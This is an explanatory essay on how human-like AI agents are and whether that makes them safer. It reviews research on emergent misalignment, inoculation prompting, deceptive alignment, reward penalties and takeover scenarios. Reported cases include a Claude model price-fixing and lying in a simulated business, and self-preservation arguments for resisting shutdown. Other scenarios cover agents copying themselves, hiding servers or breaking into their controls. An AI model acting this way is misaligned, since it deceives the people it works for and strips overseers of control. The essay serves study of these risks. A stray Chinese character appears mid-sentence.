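Developers can build highly capable systems that stay narrow or leave action to people, and these may remain the best choice for problems like hurricane forecasting. But neither the technology nor the market keeps AI within those limits, because general models have proved useful in so many fields and turning one into an agent takes little more than a loop and access to some tools. If capable AI is to stay narrow or passive, people will have to enforce that, for example through rules against combining high intelligence,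 generality and autonomy in one system.

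## How human-like are today's AI agents?

The general agents that companies now build began as imitators of human writing, so we should expect them to resemble people in some ways. How deep the resemblance goes is less clear, partly because "human-like" can mean three different things. A system can talk like a person. It can have human-like motives, meaning that what it pursues and avoids follows familiar human patterns such as loyalty, ambition or resentment. Or it can have human-like inner processing, meaning that the processes that produce its actions resemble those in a person. A system can have one of these traits without the others. A recorded announcement, for example, has human speech but no motives or human-like processing. Evidence for one trait is therefore not automatically evidence for the others.

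Nobody disputes that AI models talk like humans, and they sometimes even talk as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. OpenAI's o3 described running code on its own MacBook Pro, which did not exist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing a Pokémon game. Marks and colleagues, who collected these cases, note that Gemini's expressions of panic tended to accompany worse decisions. This hints that the resemblance to humans extends beyond speech.

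### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, propose the persona selection model, a theory of why assistants resemble people. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulating the people behind a text, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who in 2023 described chatbots as playing roles.

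The theory starts with pre-training. To predict how a story continues, a network has to keep track of what the characters know and want. For example, researchers gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he is after the same job. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. The model could hardly have written this without representing that David wanted the job and that Linda didn't know. Marks and colleagues use the term "persona" for a character that a network can simulate. A network learns a great many personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots from science fiction.

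A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. Developers give it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and the network writes the Assistant's lines, much as it wrote David's. Post-training then changes the network to make these lines more helpful and accurate. According to the theory, this fills in the details of the Assistant, but the user is still talking to a character, and the network is still predicting what that character would say. Marks and colleagues therefore think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's goals and beliefs, as readers discuss Hamlet's, without assuming that the network has any.

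Training selects a character in roughly the way that evidence changes a belief. Each training example consists of a prompt *x* and a response *y*, and it favours whichever characters *c* would have been likely to respond that way:

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(*y* | *x*, *c*)

Suppose the Assistant has a 99% chance of being helpful and a 1% chance of being malicious (all the numbers here are invented). A helpful Assistant slips a security flaw into someone's code 2% of the time, and a malicious one does so 60% of the time. One flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 30, which raises its probability from 1% to 23%. A second flawed answer raises it to 90%. But if the user had asked for flawed code to show to a class, either kind of Assistant would have supplied it, so the probability would stay at 1%.

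Real training adjusts millions of weights and does not calculate these probabilities. Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not support the strictest version of the theory, in which post-training only updates beliefs about the character. The looser version can still be tested, because it predicts that training on one kind of bad behaviour should also produce other traits of a bad character.

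### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an effect of this kind. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for a flaw, and the answers did not mention it. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment.

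They also trained models on two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One contained secure code. The other contained the same flawed code as the original dataset, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned in the standard tests. The second control is more informative because the answers were identical to those in the original dataset and only the apparent reason for giving them had changed.

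The rate of misaligned answers varies greatly with the model, the data and the questions. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reached a rate of 40% with a fairly small model whose answers remained 99% coherent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko trained the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code and asked it each of 350 questions ten times. For 65% of the questions, at least one of the ten answers was harmful. When each question was asked only once, far fewer got a harmful answer, so these models misbehave erratically.

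The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) shows that training on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, can cause it. Good advice on the same subjects did not, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The team also used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers without showing the model any examples. The model still became broadly misaligned, even though a reward carries very little information. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training drew on something the network already contained.

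The misalignment was also easy to undo. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice cut them to 0.5%. The health advice was unrelated to code, so its effect makes more sense if both kinds of training shift the same general picture of what the Assistant is like than if the earlier training had built new motives from nothing.

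One objection is that the theory could have explained a different result just as easily. Far more programmers are careless than malicious, so if the model had merely become sloppy, supporters could have said that the theory predicted that too. The objection has some force, since most of the published explanations came after the discovery, and a prediction made in advance would be better evidence. But many of the flaws in the dataset look deliberate, and the theory requires only that malice become more likely than before, not that it become the most likely explanation.

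### Inoculation prompting

The teaching control suggests a remedy for developers who have to train on flawed examples. During training, they can add an instruction to produce the flaw, then leave it out when people use the model. Two groups published this method in October 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare the effect to the difference between a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play.

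In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the technique on a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each example. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but often still used capitals. They then added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but emergent misalignment almost disappeared. A placebo instruction, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of faulty code, did not help. The instruction therefore works through its meaning, as the theory predicts.

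Other evidence supports the character explanation less clearly. Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model picks up malign intent from such answers, perhaps as a reader might suspect the writer of joking, but this is a guess. They also offer a more mechanical explanation of inoculation, in which an instruction that asks for a behaviour makes that behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the network as a whole. This explanation does not require the model to have a character.

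A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found support for the link with surprise. In four of five cases, the instructions that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training also tended to protect best against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the method can be fragile. To stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers in mathematics, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" worked much less well, even though few people would notice a difference between the two.

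Inoculation can also hide a trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Asked for its name in the unusual format that the 90 answers shared, the model said Hitler 31% of the time. Including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to almost zero in most runs. But when the researchers asked the question with that instruction included, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often led the model to say it was Hitler.

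Diluting bad data with good data can have a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly revive a suppressed behaviour put the network into an internal state close to the one it was in during inoculated training. This closeness predicts a prompt's effect better than similar wording does.

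Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. This keeps the theory's vocabulary but makes the theory less useful in practice. People also behave differently at work and at home, but a decent person does not start praising dictators when asked to answer in a format programmers use. If a model can do that, observing the Assistant in ordinary conversation may reveal little about the persona the model will adopt in an unusual task.

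### What the Assistant shares with human characters

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether the network handles the Assistant the same way it handles the people in its training text, so they look inside the network. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the first one's activity into patterns called features. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, which researchers identify by finding the texts that activate the feature most. They can then test what the feature does by adding its pattern to the network's activity or subtracting it, which is called steering.

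Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice and insecure code. From 2.1 million features, they选 1,000 that had become more active, steered the model with each, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the strongest "toxic persona". In pre-training-style text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions removed much of the misalignment.

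*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction returned them almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the texts most closely connected to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The results strongly support the claim that emergent misalignment draws on existing characters, because changing the features changed the models' behaviour.

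The Assistant's good qualities seem to have a similar origin. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity, the Assistant Axis, that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant sits at one end, near helpful professionals, and pushing the network the other way makes it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. The axis exists before post-training, when it distinguishes helpful human professionals. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits after only 0.22% of the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model, and these directions could still be used to steer the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions are as easy to detect in a base model's activity as in an assistant's.

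These results are evidence about motives as well as speech, because amplifying a feature can change what a model chooses to do. They are weaker evidence about inner processing as a whole. They show that a network uses the same concepts to model the Assistant as to model people in stories, but a novelist can use the concept of grief to write about a widow without grieving. The way a network gets from concepts to actions may still be quite unlike anything in a brain. The method may also overstate the support for the theory. Marks and colleagues point out that features inherited from human text may be easier to interpret than features that arise later, which would lead researchers to overestimate the share that is inherited. Post-training does add some new features, though in one comparison they made up less than 1% of the total.

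### Errors no person would make

Language models also fail in ways that people do not. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Researchers have also used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with requests they would normally refuse, although a human character would have no reason to be persuaded by them.

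Marks and colleagues think the theory still holds in these cases. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may not know better. Similarly, a network portraying a competent assistant can make mistakes because its own abilities are uneven. On this view, the gibberish acts on the network rather than on the Assistant, much as alcohol would impair a novelist rather than a character. The theory therefore predicts human-like intentions but not human-like execution.

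That distinction is reasonable, but if every strange action can be explained as a faulty performance, none can count as evidence against the theory. The explanation is most convincing where an independent test shows that the network lacks the relevant ability, as with counting letters. It is less convincing for the sum, which the network had just solved. The distinction should also only partly reassure people who rely on an agent, because a well-meaning character can still delete the wrong files if the network performing that character is unpredictable.

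### Human traits in unfamiliar combinations

Two studies from 2026 raise the separate question of whether the traits a model picks up form a coherent character. Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen on six kinds of bad data, then showed it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. After training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, it chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. After training on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice, it always chose the aligned description, although its answers were also often harmful. The model trained on insecure code recognised 97% of its mildest answers as its own, but only 14% of its most harmful ones.

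A mismatch between behaviour and self-description is not inhuman in itself, since people can also behave badly and think well of themselves. But the persona selection model does not explain why models made harmful by training on bad financial advice describe themselves as harmful, while those made harmful by bad legal advice do not. Preliminary analysis suggested that harmful behaviour and self-description depend on almost unrelated patterns of activity in the network. A model's account of its own motives is therefore weak evidence of what they are.

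*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested how traits pass from human characters to the Assistant by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

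In another experiment, whenever someone told a character not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about half of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. Instructing the Assistant to be dismissive reversed the preference. So the Assistant picks up habits from the characters it resembles, even though it still describes itself as an AI.

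This supports the idea that networks treat the Assistant as one character among many, but not the idea that training picks out a coherent person. A story about someone else isn't direct evidence about the Assistant, and no familiar type of person responds to a prohibition by mentioning bees. *Story Imprinting* instead proposes that networks carry a pattern from one situation to another when their internal states are similar in both. This explanation would also fit the triggers that revive the Hitler persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that two other accounts of emergent misalignment don't involve personas.

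*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the possibility that an assistant's values are a patchwork of fragments from many speakers. This seems to fit the evidence better than the idea that the assistant has a single character. Many of a current model's dispositions come from people, and knowledge of people helps to predict how those dispositions spread. But training can combine them, and attach them to triggers, in ways that no human life would.

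### Is there anything behind the character?

In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise a business's profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. A ruthless businessperson might have done the same, but so might an optimiser with no character. Marks and colleagues leave open the question of where the goal-seeking in such cases comes from.

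On one view, the network is like a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. It has its own aims, possibly very strange ones, and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. On an opposing view, the network is like an operating system, or a simulator with a person inside. It computes what the Assistant would do but has no aims of its own, just as the laws of physics have none.

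An intermediate possibility is a router, a fairly simple mechanism that selects which character the network plays. Marks and colleagues give the example of a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose training rewards the network for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob for that one question. The switch would deceive the user even though neither character is dishonest.

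AlphaZero shows that trial and error can teach a network to pursue a goal skilfully even if it has never simulated anyone. But post-training starts from a network that already contains models of many goal-seeking people, and adapting these is probably easier than building something new. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They are unsure whether adapting existing characters will remain easier as post-training grows. They also argue that post-training mostly draws out abilities a network already has, but expect that this argument may weaken. They did not notice the theory becoming less useful in 2025, even though developers expanded post-training considerably that year.

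When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual chat format, it continued them as if they were part of a programmer's notebook file. This is some evidence against the network having strong aims of its own, since such aims might be expected to show outside conversations too.

A coin-flip experiment suggests the opposite. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says they will pose a pleasant probability problem if a coin lands heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message ends just before the result, so the network has to supply the user's next word, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, whereas the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

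So post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines, which counts against the strictest operating-system view. But this does not show that the network has separate aims. The Assistant's preferences may have spread to everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to continue stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

More decisive observations are easy to describe, if hard to obtain:

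| View | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The network has its own aims | The same unexpected goal appears under many different characters and in text without an Assistant, and survives when researchers suppress the features of those characters |
| The network only simulates | Preferences change whenever the character changes, and nothing consistent remains once researchers account for the character |
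| A router selects the character | Each passage fits some character, but the switches between characters reliably serve a goal that none of them has |

Researchers could extend the coin-flip test by suppressing the features associated with the Assistant. If the preference for "heads" disappeared, leakage would be the better explanation. If it remained, that would strengthen the case that the network itself has aims. In the Olympics example, they could look for features linked to lying, which should be active if the network plays a dishonest Alice and inactive if it switches to Bob.

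Ordinary good behaviour can't show which of the three views is right, because all three predict it. Most of the experiments also use short conversations and little extra training, while the agents that cause most concern work for hours after long training that rewards results. The tests would be most informative on those agents, because they are the most likely to have developed a goal that belongs to no character.

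## Does resemblance to humans make an AI agent safer?

An AI agent whose conduct comes mostly from deep human traits could still be dangerous. It might seem less alarming than a paperclip maximiser because people have long experience of living with human motives, but those motives also lead to wars, frauds and dictatorships. The agent might also be able to make a million copies of itself, which no person has ever been able to do.

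### Why a good imitator would not take over

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the most direct case that resemblance to humans makes an AI agent safer. It considers a very advanced system trained only to predict what a human would do next. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let people die out would differ from humans in both respects, so anyone could tell it apart from a person. It would therefore be a very poor imitation, and training pushes the system towards good ones.

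If the argument works, an imitator becomes safer as it improves, because improvement only brings it closer to human behaviour. A maximiser instead exploits the flaws in its goal more thoroughly as it becomes more capable.

The premise about control is weaker than it looks, because it describes people who never had the means to take over. A faithful imitator with superhuman speed and numbers would do what a person with those advantages would do, and no person has ever had them. The premise about extinction is stronger, because it concerns what people want. The argument is therefore stronger against extinction than against a dictatorship run by machines.

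Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that imitators would be dangerous. Most of these arguments depend on the assumption that part of the imitator develops its own goal and takes over the rest.

### A goal inside the predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky made one of these arguments in 2008. To predict people well, a system sometimes has to choose what to pay attention to and which lines of thought to follow. Those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. Control over the world's resources would help with most goals, including this one. If the "attention director" making these choices inside the system were clever enough, it would notice this and try to gain control.

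Cohen and Hutter reply that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, so power that arrives later is of little use. Their main argument is that the attention director would have no reason to believe its actions affect the outside world. It needs some model of its actions' effects to choose between them, and two models fit everything that has happened so far. In the simple model, its choices affect only the calculation that produces the next prediction. In the complicated one, they also change the state of a physical computer on Earth, and can influence the outside world that way. Because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects before it finishes, the attention director has never seen evidence for the complicated model. It should therefore settle on the simple one, by Occam's razor.

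One could object that the system must understand the Earth to predict people, and that the Earth contains the computer, so the complicated model adds no complexity. Cohen and Hutter answer that knowledge of the Earth covers only what the computer actually does. A planner must also work out what would happen if it acted differently, which requires an additional component that connects each possible action to the state of that particular computer.

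This reply is convincing for a system that only predicts recorded text, but less so for a language-model agent, which runs real commands and receives the results as input. If developers also train the agent on whether those commands succeed, it gets plenty of evidence that its choices affect the world.

### Pretending to imitate

Another of the six adapts the idea of deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Suppose a network contains a planner with its own goal, and the planner can tell that the network is in training. The planner lets the network imitate humans well so that training won't change the planner, then pursues its own goal once people start using the network. During training, this network would score as well as an honest imitator.

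Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve reinforcement learning, not imitation. They question whether such a planner would arise in an imitator. It would need to represent a world that continues after the next training step and identify itself with something in that world. Neither would help it predict what a human would do, and training would produce a planner only if it helped with prediction.

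Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the planner could protect itself. To score well, the network must have another part that works out what a human would do. During training, the planner only ever approves that part's answer, a job they remark a rock could do. Training keeps adjusting the network's weights to improve its predictions, so it would tend to repurpose the planner's weights. Even if the planner and the imitator shared the same weights, the planner would probably fade. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music, then gets worse at music when its training continues with pictures alone.

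They say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network. It also doesn't show how fast the decline would be. Training tends to make only small changes to weights that hardly affect the predictions, so a planner that did almost nothing might survive for a long time.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Cohen and Hutter don't offer the same reassurance about agents that developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term without imposing the same rules on imitators. Their argument therefore applies fairly well to a base model that has only been pre-trained, but not to today's leading agents, which have also had a lot of reinforcement learning.

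Developers do try to preserve the resemblance, through the penalty they usually add for moving too far from the original model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty may not hold back an advanced agent. It usually takes this form:

KL(*π*‖*β*) = Σ *π*(*a*) log₂(*π*(*a*)/*β*(*a*))

Here *π*(*a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, and *β*(*a*) is the probability that the original model gives to it. The sum is over all possible actions, and the result is in bits. The penalty is high if the agent often takes actions to which the original model gives almost no probability. If the original model were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person, it would give zero probability to anything that person would never do, so the penalty for doing it would be infinite.

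In an unfamiliar situation, a real imitator has to give some probability to actions that the person would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. If it gives such an action a probability of 1%, an agent that also takes the action 1% of the time incurs no penalty.

The problem gets worse over a long period. Suppose the imitator assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the person starting to pursue reward regardless of the consequences after some unprecedented event. One in a million is about 2⁻²⁰, so an agent that waits for such an event and then does exactly this incurs a total penalty of about 20 bits. The total stays at about 20 bits even if the agent continues for a million steps, because after the first few steps the imitator assigns a high probability to the person continuing to behave this way.

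Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal Bayesian imitator, showing that the penalty for near-optimal pursuit of reward has an upper limit. The limit depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward and the unprecedented event. Both descriptions can be short, so the limit can be low. More training data helps very slowly because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Makers of self-driving cars have the same trouble with strange road conditions, despite enormous datasets.

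Kwa and colleagues had shown that the same penalty can fail because of large errors in the reward, but here it fails because the imitator is uncertain about people. No real network is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran a test with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the agent they trained from it exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They suggest using an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but nobody can yet build one that meets the theory's requirements.

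### Ordinary motives with superhuman abilities

Even a faithful imitator could be dangerous if it had abilities that people lack. Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues warn that ordinary human self-preservation instincts or moral flaws would be enough to make an agent with superhuman abilities a serious danger. An employee who badly wants to keep a job can usually do little to stop a dismissal, but an agent with the same wish might be able to copy itself to other computers or break into the systems that control it.

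Imitation does not limit an agent to human ability. A language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people, so it can combine knowledge that no single person has. It can use software that searches options faster than any person could, and its copies can exchange information much faster than people can talk. If the agent aims to preserve its goals rather than any particular copy of itself, making more copies is an obvious way to do that.

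The training text also includes people of every kind. Bengio and colleagues note that a prompt can bring out a particular persona, possibly one that would deceive others to gain its freedom, and that developers can't anticipate every prompt. This is one reason their proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. They also worry that some people will deliberately give AI systems a drive for self-preservation, simply because they want to interact with something more human.

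### Competition over resources

People are fairly well aligned with one another, but they still fight over scarce resources. Peter Salib and his co-author made this point in their AI Frontiers essay, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops it using game theory. Salib and Goldstein think an AI system could be a strategic threat if its goals partly conflict with people's, it can reason strategically, and it has at least moderate power to get things done.

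Under current law, companies own their AI systems. A system that shares 80% of its owner's goals is much more valuable than one that shares 40%, so a company whose system shares only 40% will want to shut it down or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its present goals, which gives it a reason to resist. Its resistance gives the company, and perhaps the government, a reason to act quickly and forcefully.

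Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. The table shows such a game with invented payoffs, listing the humans' payoff first and the AI system's second.

| | AI system stays peaceful | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| Humans attack | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

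If the AI system stays peaceful, humans get a payoff of 8 by attacking and 5 by staying peaceful. If it attacks, they get 2 by attacking too and 0 by staying peaceful. The AI system faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 2, instead of the 5 each would get if both stayed peaceful.

Threatening to punish the AI system would change little, because it already expects people to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be shut down would not work well either, because people could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems grew more capable, and the right would benefit the system only at people's expense.

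Salib and Goldstein propose instead that such systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They have in mind a very large number of small deals in which, for example, people provide computing power and an AI system provides a cure for a cancer. They don't rely on a contract in which both sides promise not to destroy each other, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Each small deal leaves both sides better off, and a side that attacked would lose all future deals. Suppose future trade is worth 10 to each side. Peace then gives each side 15, which is more than the 8 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, so peace also requires some trust.

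Bengio and colleagues think such deals depend on a balance of power. An AI system might keep an agreement only until it was strong enough to win. In the example, if it could gain 20 by attacking, trade would no longer deter it.

Salib and Goldstein address the related worry that human work will become worthless. Even an AI system that is better at everything has limited computing power, so it may gain by concentrating on what it does best and paying people to do the rest. This is a good reason for it to prefer trade to isolation. But a system that could seize people's land and electricity would be choosing between trade and conquest, and comparative advantage does not make trade the better choice. Salib and Goldstein say that the rights they propose for AI systems are "not a panacea".

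Their argument does not require the system to resemble a person, because a paperclip maximiser that could reason strategically would face the same choices. It therefore shows that resemblance does not guarantee peace, but gives no reason to think resemblance makes conflict more likely. Resemblance might even make peace more likely, since people sometimes keep promises when they could gain by breaking them.

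### Odd motives inherited from people

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI systems will not inevitably seek power, though he still thinks something could go badly wrong. The argument he rejects is that a model trained on many kinds of task will learn that power helps with all of them, and will then seek power in the real world. Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. It assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models inherit a wide range of human-like motives from pre-training. This finding is close to the persona selection model. He adds that post-training can teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model need not work out its methods from the goal alone.

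He finds a more modest argument plausible, which is that AI models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, some of which will be persistent and coherent, and that some of those persistent behaviours will be destructive. For example, a model might rebel because it has read so much science fiction about AI rebellions. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game that it can win only by defeating everyone else, or develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. It could also seek power because it had picked up the character of an evil mastermind, without having calculated that power would be useful.

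Cohen and Hutter answer a similar worry about science fiction. Someone who writes a story about a superintelligence does not know how to take over the world, so a system that imitated the writer would describe a takeover without producing a working plan. That is a good answer for a pure imitator, but an agent that had gained skill through reinforcement learning might supply the plan that the writer could not. Human-like motives and superhuman optimisation could then be more dangerous together than either alone.

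Amodei compares the risk to the way people turn out. They are raised with basic values such as not harming others, and many live by them, but an unusual brain, mistreatment or a bad environment can lead some to do severe harm. AI systems, however, vary less than people. Companies use similar training methods and may build on very few base models, so the same fault could appear in many systems at once. If each person has a 1% chance of having some dangerous trait, about one in 100 people chosen at random will have it, and the others can notice and respond. If a single model has a 1% chance of having the trait, there is a 99% chance that none of its 100 copies will have it and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average is the same, but the worst case is much worse. Real copies are somewhat less uniform than this, because the same model can behave differently in different contexts.

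Amodei's main remedy is to make the inherited character a good one. Anthropic trains Claude with a document that describes the values of a good AI system and encourages the model to treat them as its own. Amodei reports that character-level training generalises surprisingly well, but accepts that nobody can be sure it will hold in new situations.

### When ordinary ability is enough

None of this requires an agent to be much cleverer than a person. Holden Karnofsky, who earlier proposed tool AI, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that human-level systems could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the hardware that trained one system could run a great many copies.

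Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He imagines that around 2036, developers create a single system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. If developers used the same amount of computing to run copies, they would get:

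10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

This is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

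The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth as much computing as Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure reduces the number of copies to about 30 million. His figure for training is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of the computing that will be available in 2036. If training also took a tenth as much computing as he assumes, the number would fall to 3 million. Amodei, writing later, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, a million copies could do as much mental work as 10 to 100 million people.

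A large number of AI copies is dangerous only if they act together against people, and Karnofsky's post deliberately leaves aside why they would. His companion post on Cold Takes, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, stresses that they would not need malice or any other human emotion. A shopping assistant that aims to buy a television at a great price might deceive a seller because deception helps it get that price.

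People could also switch off the servers, so Karnofsky thinks the copies would first need some computers that were safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. He does not expect competition between companies to prevent this if systems from different companies are willing to cooperate. He compares the warning signs to those before a revolution, which people often see coming but cannot stop.

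These steps are speculative, and any of them could fail. But the calculation shows that "no smarter than a person" is not a safe limit. Cohen and Hutter base their reassurance on what individual humans have done, and no human has ever worked with a population of identical copies of themselves.

### How people respond to human-like systems

Resemblance to humans can do harm even when the system has no dangerous motives, because it affects how people treat the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on trust, attachment and manipulation.

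Confident, fluent language can make a system seem more reliable than it is. In three experiments by Shaw and Nave, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI assistant. Accurate advice improved their results, while faulty advice made them do worse than people without an assistant. Consulting the assistant also made them more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. The experiments did not test whether a more human-like assistant would have had a larger effect.

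Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with emotions were slightly less likely to. A human-like manner may therefore lead to misplaced trust mainly when it makes a system look competent.

The evidence on attachment concerns companion chatbots, which companies design to act like friends or partners. Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from an online forum for users of one such chatbot, Replika. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs, and occasionally put them before their own. Zhang and colleagues studied 1,131 users of another companion chatbot service, Character.AI, and found that people with fewer offline relationships were more likely to use it mainly for company. People who used it this way tended to have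 lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or revealed a lot about themselves.

Freire and colleagues caution that neither study shows that chatbots cause harm. People who post about their problems are not typical users, and lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Some users report benefits, such as support and short-term relief from loneliness.

The evidence for manipulation is more direct. De Freitas and colleagues found that some companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with messages designed to keep the conversation going. One app, Flourish, did not, so companies can choose to offer companionship without this tactic. A chatbot can manipulate users in this way without any motives of its own, because the company supplies the aim.

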